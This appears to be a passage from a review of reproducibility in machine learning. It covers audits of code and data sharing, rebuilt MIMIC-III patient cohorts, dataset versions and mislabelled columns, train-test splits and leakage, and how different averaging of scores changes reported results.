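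Hicsonmez and colleagues report that *Paper2Code*, a project on generating code from papers, found public code for even fewer papers from the same three conferences in the same year, only 20%, because it searched only the abstracts. Estimates therefore range from 20% to roughly 60% or more, depending on where the auditors look and whether they open the link.

The two audits agree much more closely on trends. For ICLR, Coakley and colleagues' slope for open code is zero from 2022 to 2024, and Hicsonmez and colleagues' rate stays between 52% and 53%. For ICML, the increase from 2023 to 2024 is 1.4 points in one audit and 1.5 in the other. This agreement is reassuring because the teams used different models and definitions. Code sharing at these conferences seems to have grown quickly until about 2022. After that, it grew much more slowly at ICLR and ICML, while at NeurIPS it kept growing until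 2024.

### Applied fields

People often say that researchers who apply machine learning in other fields share less code and data than those who publish at AI conferences. Several audits have looked at such fields. Destefanis and colleagues sampled papers on predicting software defects, and Mukhtar and colleagues had earlier examined the narrower topic of using neural networks to find faults. Sounack and colleagues covered medical models that predict diagnoses or outcomes, and *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* covered seven transportation journals.

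Vazquez, Rojas-García and colleagues (2025), in *Machine and Deep Learning for the Diagnosis, Prognosis, and Treatment*, reviewed 153 studies on cervical cancer. Sharma, Ayyala and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical code sharing practices in biomedical research*, read 453 papers from eight leading journals in computational biology. Not all of those papers are about machine learning, but they make a useful comparison because their authors depend heavily on code.

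| Field | Papers examined | Code | Data | What counted as shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI conferences | Empirical papers at five conferences, 2024 | 69% | 91% | A stated link or release for code; any well-known or properly cited public dataset |
| AI and computer-vision conferences | 17,908 papers, 2025 | 47% | – | A repository that downloads and holds training or test code |
| Software faults, neural networks only | 56 papers, 2019–2022 | 64% | – | A working repository with code |
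| Computational biology | 453 papers, 2016–2021 | 50% | 70% of 204 papers | Any analysis code; raw data, asked only of papers that produced their own |
| Software defects | 101 papers, 2019–2023 | 19% | 66% | A link to analysis code; a link or exact reference to the data, whoever released them |
| Medical prediction models | 3,967 papers, to August 2025 | 12% | – | A repository that downloads and holds code, or code reported in a supplement or on a site the tool could not open |
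| Transportation | 10,480 quantitative papers, 2019–2024 | 5% | 4% own, 29% reused | The authors' own code; a data repository created by the authors, or a cited public dataset |
| Cervical cancer | 153 papers, 2015–2025 | 4% | 13% | Code or data that the reviewers recorded as freely available |

The cervical cancer reviewers recorded six studies as having code and 145 as having none, which leaves two unaccounted for. In medical prediction, the code-sharing rate is rising slowly, from 14.5% in 2024 to 15.8% in 2025, about the same as at the AI conferences in 2014.

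In the computational biology audit, code sharing grew only a little, if at all, after 2016. Sharma and colleagues report a rise from 7.3% in 2016 to 49.9% in 2021, but these percentages are cumulative. Each one divides all the papers with code so far by the 453 papers from all six years, so it cannot fall from one year to the next. The 7.3% is about 33 papers, or roughly 44% of those published in 2016, compared with about 51% for the later five years together.

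On average, applied papers come with code less often. The gap remains among audits that opened the repositories, which found code for 47% of papers at AI and vision conferences and 12% in medical prediction. But rates vary widely among applied fields, and the fault-prediction papers share code more often than the conference papers in the stricter audit.

### Why the rates differ so much

Authors in these fields would probably cite confidentiality first as their reason for not sharing data, and it does explain much of the missing data. In the cervical cancer review, 98 studies had no available data and another 35 offered data on request. Transportation researchers often depend on ticketing and location records that belong to companies.

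However, confidentiality is a poor explanation for missing code. Destefanis and colleagues examined 101 papers on defect prediction, a field with no patients to protect. Almost all of them reused existing datasets, mostly from a public collection called Promise, but only 19 linked to their code. In the medical audit, 46 of the 80 prediction papers (58%) in *Nature Communications*, *npj Digital Medicine*, *PLOS Digital Health* and *PLOS Medicine* came with code. The rate was far lower in the rest of the sample, which covered the same kind of medical problem.

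All four journals give authors guidance on sharing code, and the editors of *npj Digital Medicine* reserve the right to reject a paper if important code is unavailable. At the other extreme, 17 of the 71 journals with more than ten papers in the sample had no papers with code. This suggests that a journal's expectations strongly affect whether its papers share code, though authors who already write good code may also choose the four journals.

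It is also unclear whether reporting guidelines increase sharing. Every paper in the medical sample cites TRIPOD, a guideline for reporting prediction models, or its 2024 update, TRIPOD+AI, which added an item on code. In 2025, 29.7% of papers citing only the update shared code, compared with 11.8% of those citing only the original. The update may have prompted some authors to share, but people who cite a guideline about AI are more likely to be programmers. Sounack and colleagues acknowledge that differences in study type or journal could explain part of the gap. This doesn't conflict with the results on conference checklists, since conference authors were already used to sharing.

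The team used a statistical model to compare papers in the transportation journals on similar topics, of similar age and from the same region. The odds of having code were about 2.2 times as high in Parts B and C of *Transportation Research* as in the other journals. Part C's scope statement explicitly promotes open science. Code was available for about 15% of papers on data-driven modelling and prediction, the topic closest to machine learning, which is still far below the rate at the AI conferences. For papers on supply chains and markets, the figure was under 1%.

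Authors may also have less to gain from sharing in some fields. At the AI and vision conferences, papers with code had more than twice as many citations on average as papers without it. The transportation audit found no difference in citations or in the time a paper spent under review. Neither comparison shows what effect sharing itself has.

The way an audit samples papers also has a large effect on its results. The two software audits cover nearly the same problem in overlapping years, but Mukhtar and colleagues found that 64% of 56 papers shared code, while Destefanis and colleagues found that 19% of 101 did. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Mukhtar and colleagues looked at neural-network papers from software engineering conferences. Destefanis and colleagues drew at random from all relevant papers in Scopus, a large database of publications, and their sample came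 from 74 different journals and conferences. Two of the sampled papers contained the garbled wording typical of "paper mills", which sell fake papers. The AI conference audits are closer to the Mukhtar audit, since they include only the most competitive venues. A random sample of all AI papers would probably show much less sharing than 69%, so comparing five elite conferences with a whole applied field exaggerates the difference between the fields.

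The medical sample probably overstates how often papers share, while the Scopus sample errs in the other direction. Sounack and colleagues included only papers that are free to read and cite a reporting guideline, and people who write such papers may be more careful than most. The rate for all medical prediction research could therefore be lower than 12%.

Stricter criteria explain little of the gap between the audits' code-sharing rates. If Sounack and colleagues had counted every link they extracted, without opening any, their rate would have been 13%. Counting every link in the fault-prediction audit would raise its rate from 64% to 73%. Destefanis and colleagues did not require links to work and still found a rate of 19%. In the transportation audit, 81 of the 528 papers marked as having code have no recorded link to a code repository, and excluding them would lower the rate from 5% to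 4%.

### When reused data count as shared

The definition matters far more for data. The transportation audit counted authors' own repositories separately from citations to public datasets, so one can calculate the rate both ways. Of the 10,480 papers, 372 (3.5%) had a repository of their own, while 3,278 (31%) had either that or a citation to public data, about nine times as many.

The choice also mixes two groups of authors who behave very differently, as their code shows:

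| What the authors did about data | Papers | Share with code |
|---|---|---|
| Created a data repository | 372 | 79% |
| Only cited or linked to a public dataset | 2,906 | 3.3% |
| Neither | 7,202 | 1.9% |

Authors who only reused public data shared code almost as rarely as authors with no open data. The 79% may be somewhat too high, because a single repository can hold both code and data and receive both labels. Human raters also agreed least on the labels for data repositories. But such errors could hardly account for the gap between 79% and 3%.

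In the cervical cancer review, Vazquez and colleagues explain that the 20 studies with available data could report it as available because they used public collections of Pap smear images, such as SIPaKMeD and Herlev. The 13% therefore measures benchmark reuse, and the share of studies that released new patient data is probably close to zero. The 66% for defect prediction is also mostly reuse. It would be higher under the rule used for the AI conferences, because Destefanis and colleagues rejected vague references to a general repository and references that left the version unclear.

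Papers that reuse data are sometimes more likely to include code. In the computational biology journals, 62% of the papers that analysed existing data came with code, compared with 36% of those that produced their own. Authors without new data have mainly their analysis to offer, which may be a reason to publish their code in a field where readers expect it.

Sharma and colleagues also left papers that only reuse public datasets out of their data-sharing rate. They looked for raw data only in the 204 papers whose authors had generated some, and found them for 70%. This distinction would be harder to apply at AI conferences, where many authors process a benchmark heavily without collecting anything new.

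## Why does a dataset's name not tell you which data were used?

A researcher who writes "we used MIMIC-III" has named the raw data but not the table the model trained on. Two teams can start from the same files and end up with very different tables, because each team chooses which patients to keep, how to treat bad or missing values, and how to define the outcome.

In *Reproducibility in critical care*, Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017) measured how much such tables can differ. All three had helped create MIMIC-III, so they were well placed to work out what other researchers had done with it.

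### Rebuilding 38 patient groups

The team looked for papers that used MIMIC-III or its predecessor, MIMIC-II, to predict whether intensive-care patients would die. Among 328 studies that used the database, they found 27 such papers and added nine from reference lists. They dropped six that relied on waveform recordings or didn't report an AUC, and two whose selection criteria they could not reconstruct. The remaining 28 papers contained 38 experiments, which differed in their patients, time windows or definitions of death.

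For each experiment, Johnson and colleagues applied the paper's stated selection criteria to MIMIC-III and compared the resulting group of patients with the published one. They did not write to any authors, because they wanted to know whether the publication alone was enough to recreate the group. Only three of the 28 papers had open code.

They report that half of the rebuilt groups were at least 25% larger or smaller than the paper reported, but the sizes in their tables put it at 17 of 38, or 45%. The table below shows the largest gap, 11,767 patients, and some other cases.

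| Patient group | Reported size | Rebuilt size | Reported deaths | Rebuilt deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with more than six clinical notes and 100 words in total | 10,202 | 21,969 | Not given | 13.5% |
| Patients with one diagnosis code for acute kidney injury | 1,400 | 4,741 | 30.7% | 23.9% |
| Medical intensive-care patients with alcohol withdrawal | 3,054 | 1,985 | 12.8% | 13.8% |
| Group described in a PhD thesis, deaths within 30 days of leaving intensive care | 10,066 | 10,696 | 17.0% | 6.4% |
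| PhysioNet 2012 subset (four experiments) | 4,000 | 4,000 | 13.9% in two papers | 14.4% |

In seven experiments, the rebuilt group of patients was exactly the same size as the original. Four of these used a fixed set of 4,000 patients from a competition that PhysioNet ran in 2012, so no selection was needed. The other three came from one paper that drew a random sample of 11,648 patients, and the rebuilt sample simply has the same size. Of the remaining 31 groups, 17 (55%) were off by 25% or more.

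Even on the PhysioNet subset, an equal number of patients does not prove that the data were the same. Two of the papers reported that 13.85% of the patients died, but the rebuilt data gave 14.35%. That is 20 more deaths among 4,000 patients, so either the patients or the outcome labels differed slightly.

The group rebuilt from the PhD thesis came within 7% of its published size. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to the thesis having room for details that a conference paper leaves out. This is a single case, but it fits the pattern that rebuilt groups came close to their published size where someone had recorded the selection in a file or described it at length.

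The gaps could be understated, since the two papers the team dropped would probably have been among the worst matches. One of them studied patients with a type of lung failure that can only be identified by searching the text of chest X-ray reports. But two papers out of 30 would not have changed the overall result much. The gaps could also be overstated, because a few emails to authors would surely have closed some of them, and the team may have made mistakes when rebuilding some of the groups.

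Of the 31 groups that did not match exactly, 27 were larger than the original, even though the team had also applied its own exclusions to every group, removing children, invalid admissions, organ-donor records and stays of under four hours. The most likely explanation is that many authors had applied filters they never wrote down.

Johnson and colleagues trained two standard models on every rebuilt group, without tuning them. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, did at least as well as the paper's best model in 82% of cases, and logistic regression did so in 64%. Because the patients differ from those in the original papers, we can't conclude from these comparisons that the published models were poor. Many of the papers also used death prediction only as a quick check on a model built for another purpose. Still, the team's broader point seems right. If a basic model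 on a slightly different table can beat a new method, a reader who can't recover the paper's table can't tell where an improvement came from.

### Versions and copies

A dataset's name often covers several releases. MIMIC-II holds admissions from 2001 to 2008, and MIMIC-III adds four more years. Removing the newer patients from MIMIC-III does not recover MIMIC-II, because two other things changed. MIMIC-III takes admission and discharge times from the hospital's administrative records instead of the intensive-care system, which usually shifts them by up to a few hours. A rule such as "stays of at least 24 hours" can therefore select different patients. MIMIC-II also included precalculated severity scores, which MIMIC-III does not. Some papers excluded patients without a score, and anyone repeating that step with MIMIC-III has to calculate the scores with newer code.

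Copies of small datasets vary too. Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking*, describe how versions of Iris, a widely used table of flower measurements, circulated for years with different values for the 35th, 38th and 90th flowers. The differences are tiny, but because of them published scores on Iris are not strictly comparable. Longjohn and colleagues recommend that repositories assign a new version number whenever a file changes.

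Copies of the heart disease data from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection at the University of California, Irvine, can differ by much more. The original file from the Cleveland site has 303 patients. Pattabhi (2026), in *Typical Angina, Reversed*, matched popular copies to the original row by row. One copy on the data-science site Kaggle, with 386,000 downloads, has 1,025 rows but only 302 different patients. It also reverses the outcome column, so a model that seems to predict disease is predicting its absence. A paper that names only "the UCI heart disease dataset" could have used either file, and a random split of the larger one would put many of the same patients in both training and test data.

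### Which records stay

Most of the mismatches that Johnson and colleagues could trace came from selection rules that seem clear but turn out to be ambiguous when someone programs them. Papers left out the minimum length of stay, the age at which a patient counts as an adult, or whether a patient's second stay counted. In one paper, the team found no criteria for a group of 19,714 patients, and when the team applied basic exclusions of its own, 26,508 patients remained. "Medical intensive-care patients" could mean people physically in the medical unit or people under the care of its doctors, and the two groups can differ. The team found the rule "at least one heart rate observation" much easier to apply than "excluded patients missing data".

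Small differences in wording can change which of two groups is larger. Two of the papers selected adults, one with a minimum stay of 17 hours and the other with a minimum of 24, along with some other conditions. The 24-hour group has 4,240 more patients than the 17-hour group in the published figures, but 851 fewer in the rebuilt figures.

The same problem exists in fields with much simpler data. Researchers usually test recommender systems, which suggest films or products, on public logs of who rated or bought what. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, coded how 517 papers prepared such logs. The most common step is a "k-core" filter, which removes users and items with fewer than k interactions.

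Suppose k is 5, so users and films need at least five ratings to stay in the data. A researcher drops a user who has rated only four films, which leaves one of those films with four ratings instead of five. A single-pass filter keeps that film. An iterative filter removes it and keeps checking until every remaining user and film has at least five ratings. The two procedures can produce different datasets from the same log, and Mancino and colleagues found almost no papers that specified the iterative one. They describe the rest as single-pass filters in one passage and as ambiguous in another, and ambiguous is the safer assumption.

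### Gaps, impossible values and derived features

After choosing the patients, researchers must still decide which of their measurements to keep. MIMIC-III contains a heart rate of 9,999,999 beats per minute. Subedar, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, tested eleven filters separately on the database's vital signs. Their heart-rate filter removed the 507 of 1,158,296 records (0.04%) with values outside the range 1 to 600. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, fell from 9,291.5 to 24.4, while the median stayed at 86. If a paper mentions removing outliers without giving the limits, readers have to guess them. Subedar and colleagues set their upper limit at 600 because a heart in ventricular fibrillation can reach about 500 beats per minute, so a stricter limit could remove real emergencies.

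Papers also fill in missing values differently. Harutyunyan and colleagues carry the last measurement forward or insert a typical value, while Subedar and colleagues put a zero in any cell that is still empty when training starts. If nobody recorded a patient's pulse for an hour, the first table therefore has a plausible heart rate for that hour and the second has zero.

Some researchers avoid the problem by dropping patients with too many gaps, which changes the question as well as the data. Staff often stop recording vital signs when a patient goes for surgery or a scan, so the gaps are probably related to how ill the patient is. One filter dropped everyone with at least 10% of their hourly values missing or zero. Subedar and colleagues write in one passage that this filter improved death prediction and in another that all filters of this type harmed it, so the direction of the effect is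 unclear. Their warning that two studies with different filters may be solving problems of different difficulty is better supported.

Derived features, which are calculated from the raw columns, are even harder to recover from a paper's text. CARTE, a pretrained model for making predictions from tables, was tested on 51 datasets. *Towards Benchmarking Foundation Models for Tabular Data With Text* (2025) reports that the loading code makes heavy, dataset-specific changes to roughly ten of them, although the CARTE paper mentions only "minimal preprocessing". These changes could be discovered because the loading code was public. With only the raw tables and the paper, an independent team would have had little chance of getting the same inputs.

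### What the columns mean

A reader also has to know what the model was predicting. Three of the papers that Johnson and colleagues rebuilt predicted death within 30 days of leaving hospital. The papers reported death rates of 3.2% to 3.7%, but the rebuilt groups had rates of 16% to 17%. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the papers left out patients who died in hospital. That would be sensible for this question, but the papers never stated it. For the PhD thesis, the rebuilt group was nearly the same size as the original, but the reported death rate was 17.0% and the rebuilt one was 6.35%, or about 1,700 deaths against 700. The two teams apparently counted deaths differently.

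The BUPA liver disorders dataset, another classic from the UCI repository, is a clear case of a misread label. It has 345 records, each for one man. The seven columns are five blood test results, the amount he drinks per day and a "selector". The intended task is to predict drinking from the blood tests. The dataset's creators added the selector only to mark which records were for training and which for testing.

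The original documentation did not explain clearly that the selector shows which part of the data a man's record was assigned to, and according to Longjohn and colleagues, many highly cited papers treated it as the diagnosis. A model that does well on that task has learned to guess that assignment. Longjohn and colleagues quote an earlier paper's description of the findings as "meaningless results". *Extending the Tsetlin Machine With Integer-Weighted Clauses for Increased Interpretability* (2020) credits McDermott and Forsyth with pointing out the mistake. Forsyth had donated the dataset.

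*Cost-Sensitive Classification* (1995) avoids this mistake by ignoring the selector and dividing the men into those who have fewer than three drinks a day and those who have three or more. Yet *Hybrid Adaptive Neuro-Fuzzy Inference System for Diagnosing the Liver Disorders* (2019) describes the selector, which is the seventh field, as separating healthy from ill people, and a few lines later lists it as a field for splitting the data into two sets. In one of its prompts, *Large Language Models for Automated Cross-Domain Machine Learning Task Type Identification* (2026) describes the selector as unsuitable as a target and uses the number of drinks instead. All of these papers used the same public file, but between them they set at least three different prediction tasks.

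Documentation errors can also persist through decades of use. The documentation for the UCI heart disease file lists chest pain codes from 1, typical angina (the classic pain of heart disease), to 4, no symptoms. Pattabhi shows that the order is reversed. At the three sites with usable raw records, 93–96% of the patients coded 4 had all three classic features of angina. Pattabhi then read 124 papers, found by searching for studies that explain their models' predictions on these data. Of the 32 that reported whether a named type of chest pain raised or lowered the risk, 25 gave the wrong direction, and none of the 124 mentioned the reversal.

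Benchmark scores did not reveal this error, because renaming a category hardly affects what most models predict. In Pattabhi's tests, the AUC of standard models changed by at most 0.002. Someone could therefore reproduce a paper's score and a false medical conclusion along with it.

### Rebuilding a detector from its description

Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology*, give a more recent example of poorly described data than the 2017 MIMIC study. They rebuilt a published program that finds flaws in scanned microscope slides, such as blurred areas, pen marks, folds and air bubbles. The slides and their annotations are public, but the program's code had not been released.

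The program learns what clean tissue looks like from small square patches of the slides. The original paper reported 63,000 clean training patches. Moutselos and Maglogiannis took patches from 16 training slides, the number given in that paper's dataset section, and got 2,185. The original paper did not specify how far apart the patches should be, how much tissue a patch must contain or at what magnification to measure the tissue. Closer spacing alone would have multiplied the count several times.

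They also had to decide where on a slide to look for flaws, because the program raises false alarms all over the empty background if it searches the whole slide. They used a common method that recognises tissue by its colour and brightness. Blurring weakens the colour and raises the brightness, so the method mistook many blurred areas for background. It discarded 41.4% of the area that annotators had marked as out of focus, compared with 2.6% of the air bubbles. The rebuilt program's predictions covered 89% of the out-of-focus area that remained, but only 53% of all the out-of-focus area, including what the method had discarded.

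On the same 24 test slides, the rebuilt program had an F1 of 0.688, against a published 0.784, even though it had the advantage of thresholds the team had chosen on those slides. Moutselos and Maglogiannis cannot say how much of the shortfall comes from the missing patches. By contrast, the finished output that the developers of GrandQC, the comparison program, had released for these slides scored 0.755, against a published 0.762. The original paper had ranked its own program above GrandQC, and the rebuilt version ranks below it, but with so few slides neither order is statistically reliable. This is one method on one small benchmark, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about other fields.

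### How often authors fill in the missing steps

Mancino and colleagues found that 315 of the 517 papers they reviewed (61%) clearly described the operations applied to the log. The other 202 left them out or pointed to earlier work without details. Three quarters of the papers came from highly ranked conferences and journals, so the whole field is unlikely to do better. The 61% is an overestimate, since many of those descriptions would include a k-core filter without specifying the number of passes.

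In the fault-prediction audit, Mukhtar and colleagues looked for the processed data. About 70% of the 56 papers used existing public datasets. Preprocessing was described in 36 papers, but only 24 shared the resulting dataset. For the other 12, a reader has to repeat the processing and may not get the same records. The remaining 20 papers described no preprocessing, though some of them may have used the data unprocessed. More than two thirds of the repositories that the team could open contained preprocessing code, so a reader can sometimes rebuild a processed dataset that a paper did not share.

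Researchers can avoid most of this by using a version that has already been selected and frozen, as the four experiments on the PhysioNet subset did. Amazon's product reviews, for example, circulate in a "5-core" version. But everyone who uses such a version inherits the same selection. Mancino and colleagues worry that after years of testing on active users and popular items, researchers know much less about how their systems serve people with only a few purchases, who are often the hardest to serve.

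## Why do the split and the scoring rules have to come from the paper?

Two teams can start from the same records and still run different experiments, because each team has to decide which records to hold back for testing and how to turn predictions into a score. A few benchmarks come with some of these choices already made. MNIST, for example, has a fixed test set, so authors only have to confirm that they used it. But many public datasets are a single file with no test set marked, so readers need the paper or its files to learn what the authors did.

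### What a missing split leaves open

To rebuild a split, a reader needs to know:

- which records the authors put in the test set;
- which unit they kept together, since they could assign single records at random or keep everything from one patient, school or customer on the same side;
- whether they respected time, so that the model trained only on records older than the ones it had to predict;
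- which random seed they used, if they drew the test set at random.

The best way for a paper to share its split is to include a file that lists the record identifiers in each part. *PRAISE* (2026), a workflow for scientists who don't program, advises authors to record and report the random seed. A seed is a weaker substitute for the file because it gives the same split only if the records are in the same order and the software draws random numbers in the same way.

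Two equally sound random splits will give different scores. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time in general and the test set has 200 records. Its measured accuracy will typically differ from 90% by about 2.1 percentage points, the standard error (√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200) = 0.021). The same model could easily score 88% on one test set and 92% on another.

If two papers each draw their own 200 test records, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √2 times that of a single score, or 3.0 points. Two equally good models would then differ by two points or more over half the time. A two-point improvement over a published score is therefore very weak evidence of a better model if the new test used a different, unrecorded split. Testing both models on the same 200 records gives a much more precise comparison, because researchers can count the records that one model got right and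 the other got wrong.

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks*, drew 100 random 80/20 splits of each of seven public education datasets. On the smallest, with 145 students, a linear model beat always guessing the average grade in 83 of the 100 splits. Someone who ran a single split could have honestly reported either result. On the largest, with 32,593 records, the model beat the average every time, and its error hardly varied between splits. Failing to record the seed used for the split therefore matters most for small datasets.

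The choice of unit to split by can matter for a dataset of any size. Ma and Zhang also held out whole schools, courses or other groups, so that each model was tested on groups absent from its training data. They scored the models with R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model explains. An R² of zero is no better than guessing the average. On the UCI Student dataset (649 students at two schools), the linear model's R² fell from 0.242 with random splits to −0.097 with schools held out. The smaller training set could explain some of this fall, since holding out the larger school leaves only 226 students to train on. Holding out groups removed the whole score on three of the six datasets that recorded groups, and left 79% to 87% of it on the other three.

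Both kinds of split are valid. A random split estimates how well the model would do for another student at the same schools, while a split by school estimates how well it would do at a new school. A reader can't tell from "80/20" alone which split the paper used.

### One CT model under two splits

The unit of the split matters even more when records from the same person are nearly identical. Putting some in the training set and others in the test set causes data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model during training or selection and inflates the score.

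In *CTSCAN*, Ivchenko (2026) measured this on chest CT scans. A CT scan is a stack of cross-sections called slices, and neighbouring slices look much alike. The model's task is segmentation, which here means marking the pixels that show hazy patches (ground glass), denser areas (consolidation) or fluid around the lungs. The dataset's 10,423 slices come from only 89 cases.

The original training notebook pooled all the slices and split them at random, so all 89 cases had slices in both the training and test sets. Ivchenko built a second split that kept each case's slices together, with 70 cases for training, 9 for validation and 10 for testing. He trained the same network, an FPN, with identical settings under both splits, using three random seeds for each. The score is the Dice coefficient, which measures how well the predicted area overlaps the true one, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (perfect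 overlap).

| Model | Slices mixed | Patients separated |
|---|---|---|
| FPN, same settings, mean of three seeds | 0.6665 | 0.2066 |
| U-Net (a different network), mean of three seeds | 0.7098 | 0.2472 |
| Best tuned model, single run | 0.6811 | 0.3490 |

The FPN's score fell by 69% on patients who were not in its training data. The tuned models' results suggest that 0.21 understates what is achievable on new patients, but their scores still fell by almost half.

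The direction of this result is much more certain than its size. The patient-separated test set has only ten cases, and 78 of the 89 cases come from one source. The three seeds changed the training but not the test cases, so the spread between runs doesn't show how much the score would change with ten other patients.

A stated ratio would not have revealed any of this, since authors can write "80/10/10" whether they divided slices or patients. Coakley and colleagues' rule accepts bare percentages, so it would count the split as documented either way. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied researchers, is stricter. It lists "10-fold CV" without a stated independent unit as a reporting failure, and asks authors to name the identifier they grouped by and confirm that no group appears on both sides of the split.

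### How recommender researchers split their logs

Recommender systems are a good field for seeing the problem at scale because a log of who rated or bought what can be split in many defensible ways. Mancino and colleagues surveyed 517 papers and coded the split for every dataset each paper used, which gave 1,497 paper-dataset pairs. Their survey also covered filtering.

| Type of split | What goes into the test set | Share of pairs |
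|---|---|---|
| Random hold-out | A random share of all interactions, or of each user's | 35.8% |
| Random leave-one-out | One random interaction per user | 21.2% |
| Temporal leave-one-out | Each user's last interaction | 14.5% |
| Temporal hold-out | The latest interactions, overall or for each user | 12.3% |
| Fixed or inherited | Whatever the dataset's publisher or an earlier paper chose | 8.4% |
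| Hybrid, custom or cross-validation | Varies | 4.1% |
| Not declared | Unknown | 3.7% |

The 3.7% undeclared share covers only cases where Mancino and colleagues could not work out even the broad type of split. "Random 80/20" counts as declared, although it could mean 20% of each user's history or 20% of the whole log, which might put everything that one user did into the test set. The undeclared share varies by subfield, from 2% for models that predict a user's next action to 10% for recommenders that use language models.

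Said and Bellogín (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, found far more gaps. They reviewed 50 papers from a conference track dedicated to reproducibility, where authors should be unusually careful, and 29 did not report the type of split. The sample includes 16 papers that present datasets or tools and three surveys, some of which may have had nothing to split. But even if all 19 were among the 29, ten of the remaining 31 papers, about a third, would still lack the information.

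Even when a paper names the type of split, readers still can't tell whether all the training data came before the test data. Under temporal leave-one-out, the model predicts each user's last interaction, but users stop at different dates. Suppose Ana's last purchase was in March and Ben's was in December. The model trains on what Ben bought in November and is then tested on what Ana bought in March, when a real shop could not have had Ben's November data. *SplitLight* (Volodkevich, Anikin and colleagues, 2026) checked a leave-one-out split of Diginetica, a log of online shopping, and found this kind of leakage for 89% of the items the model had to predict.

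Even so, leave-one-out remains popular. *Codebook-Based Semantic IDs in Generative Recommendation* (2026) audited 124 papers from 2023 to 2026 on recommenders that generate the code of the next item. Of those papers, 88% used leave-one-out or a similar split, and 12% used a single cut-off date for all users.

A single cut-off date prevents the leak but leaves other choices open. Volodkevich and colleagues report that 34% of the interactions in one Diginetica test set involve items that never appear in the training data. Authors can keep or drop these interactions, and the two options test different abilities. On MovieLens 1M, a standard set of film ratings, the newest 10% of the ratings cover nearly 76% of the period, so a reader told only "90/10 by time" cannot tell how far ahead the model has to predict. If several of a user's interactions have the same timestamp, which one counts as the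 "last" depends on how the software breaks ties.

Volodkevich and colleagues therefore think it is often not enough to state the type and ratio of a split. They want authors to specify which data the model trains on, which it receives as input during testing, which it has to predict, and which the authors excluded.

### Giving every split a name

One remedy is to give each split an identifier that other researchers can cite. In *BARS*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2022) built a public benchmark for recommender systems on this idea. They complained that most researchers made their own splits and published neither the seed nor the processed data.

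Criteo, for example, is a log of 46 million online advertisements that people did or didn't click. In BARS, Criteo_x4 is one particular division of that log into training, validation and test records. Its default evaluation protocol drops feature values that appear fewer than 10 times and represents each remaining value by 16 numbers. If a team uses 40 numbers instead, its results belong under a new identifier, Criteo_x4_002. Scores with the same identifier are directly comparable. BARS requires seven artifacts for every result: the dataset, the split identifier, the protocol, the model's code, its hyperparameters, the running log and the evaluation results.

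Reusing a known split also saves work. Zhu and colleagues compared models that pick candidate items, and they could copy about half of the scores from earlier papers because those papers had used the same evaluation settings. However, a split with an identifier can still be a poor one, even though its scores are comparable. For example, Criteo_x4 is a random split, so the training data can include clicks that happened after some of those in the test set.

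Others have since extended this work. *From Variability to Stability* (2024) called BARS the most advanced benchmark of its kind, but criticised it for covering only three datasets in its main recommendation task and for ranking models on each dataset separately. The paper proposed a way to compare models across many datasets and tested it on 11 algorithms. *DataRec* (2024), a programming library by Mancino and several of the same colleagues, standardises how researchers prepare and manage these datasets. SplitLight lets people check a finished split for leaks and unseen items.

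Reporting in ordinary papers seems to have changed less than the tools. Of the 50 papers that Said and Bellogín reviewed, 42 appeared in 2023 or later, after BARS. At least 21 of those 42 omitted the type of split, even if all eight earlier papers did too.

### One set of predictions, several scores

Two teams that use the same split and produce identical predictions can still report different scores. Suppose a test set has 100 records, 90 in class A and 10 in class B. A model labels 88 of the A records and 4 of the B records correctly, and mislabels the other two A records as B and the other six B records as A.

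| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 88 ÷ 94 = 0.94 | 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67 |
| Recall | 88 ÷ 90 = 0.98 | 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40 |
| F1 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

There are three common ways to combine the two F1 values. Micro F1 pools all 100 predictions, which for a task like this equals accuracy, 92 ÷ 100 = 0.92. Weighted F1 averages the classes in proportion to their size, which gives 0.9 × 0.957 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.91. Macro F1 weights both classes equally, which gives (0.957 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.73. A paper that reports "F1 = 0.92" and a reproduction that finds 0.73 could therefore have the same prediction for every record. Some people instead calculate macro F1 by averaging precision and recall across the classes before combining them, which gives 0.74 here.

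The choice can also change which model scores best. Suppose a second model gets 80 of the A records and 8 of the B records right, and a third always answers A.

| | First model | Second model | Always A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro F1 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Macro F1 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.47 |

By micro F1, the second model is worse than one that has learned nothing, but by macro F1 it is the best of the three. If B is a rare disease, macro F1 is probably closer to what a doctor cares about. Authors should choose the average for a reason like this and state it.

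An average score also depends on how the scoring script treats a class that is absent. Ivchenko's Dice score is the plain average over the three lung findings. With mixed slices, the FPN scored 0.7437 on fluid around the lungs, but 0.2487 overall on the cases from PleThora, the largest of his three sources. The second number is almost exactly a third of the first, and the same ratio appears under the patient-separated split. PleThora's labels probably mark only the fluid, and the script probably gave a zero for each of the two missing findings. If so, a script that skipped the missing findings would have given about 0.75 for the same predictions.

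Said and Bellogín counted 62 different metrics in their 50 papers. Even if two recommender-system papers use the same split and the same metric, their scores may not be comparable, because the score also depends on which items the model has to rank. Many researchers rank the held-out item against a small random sample of items that the user never chose. Zhu and colleagues rank it against the whole catalogue, which has 91,599 items in their Amazon books data. Finding the right book among a hundred is far easier.

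A single metric name can refer to several formulas. Survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event such as death, relies heavily on the concordance index (C-index), a measure of how well a model orders people by risk. Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026) note in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* that researchers use several versions of the C-index, which can rank methods differently on the same data.

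### Choices that authors make along the way

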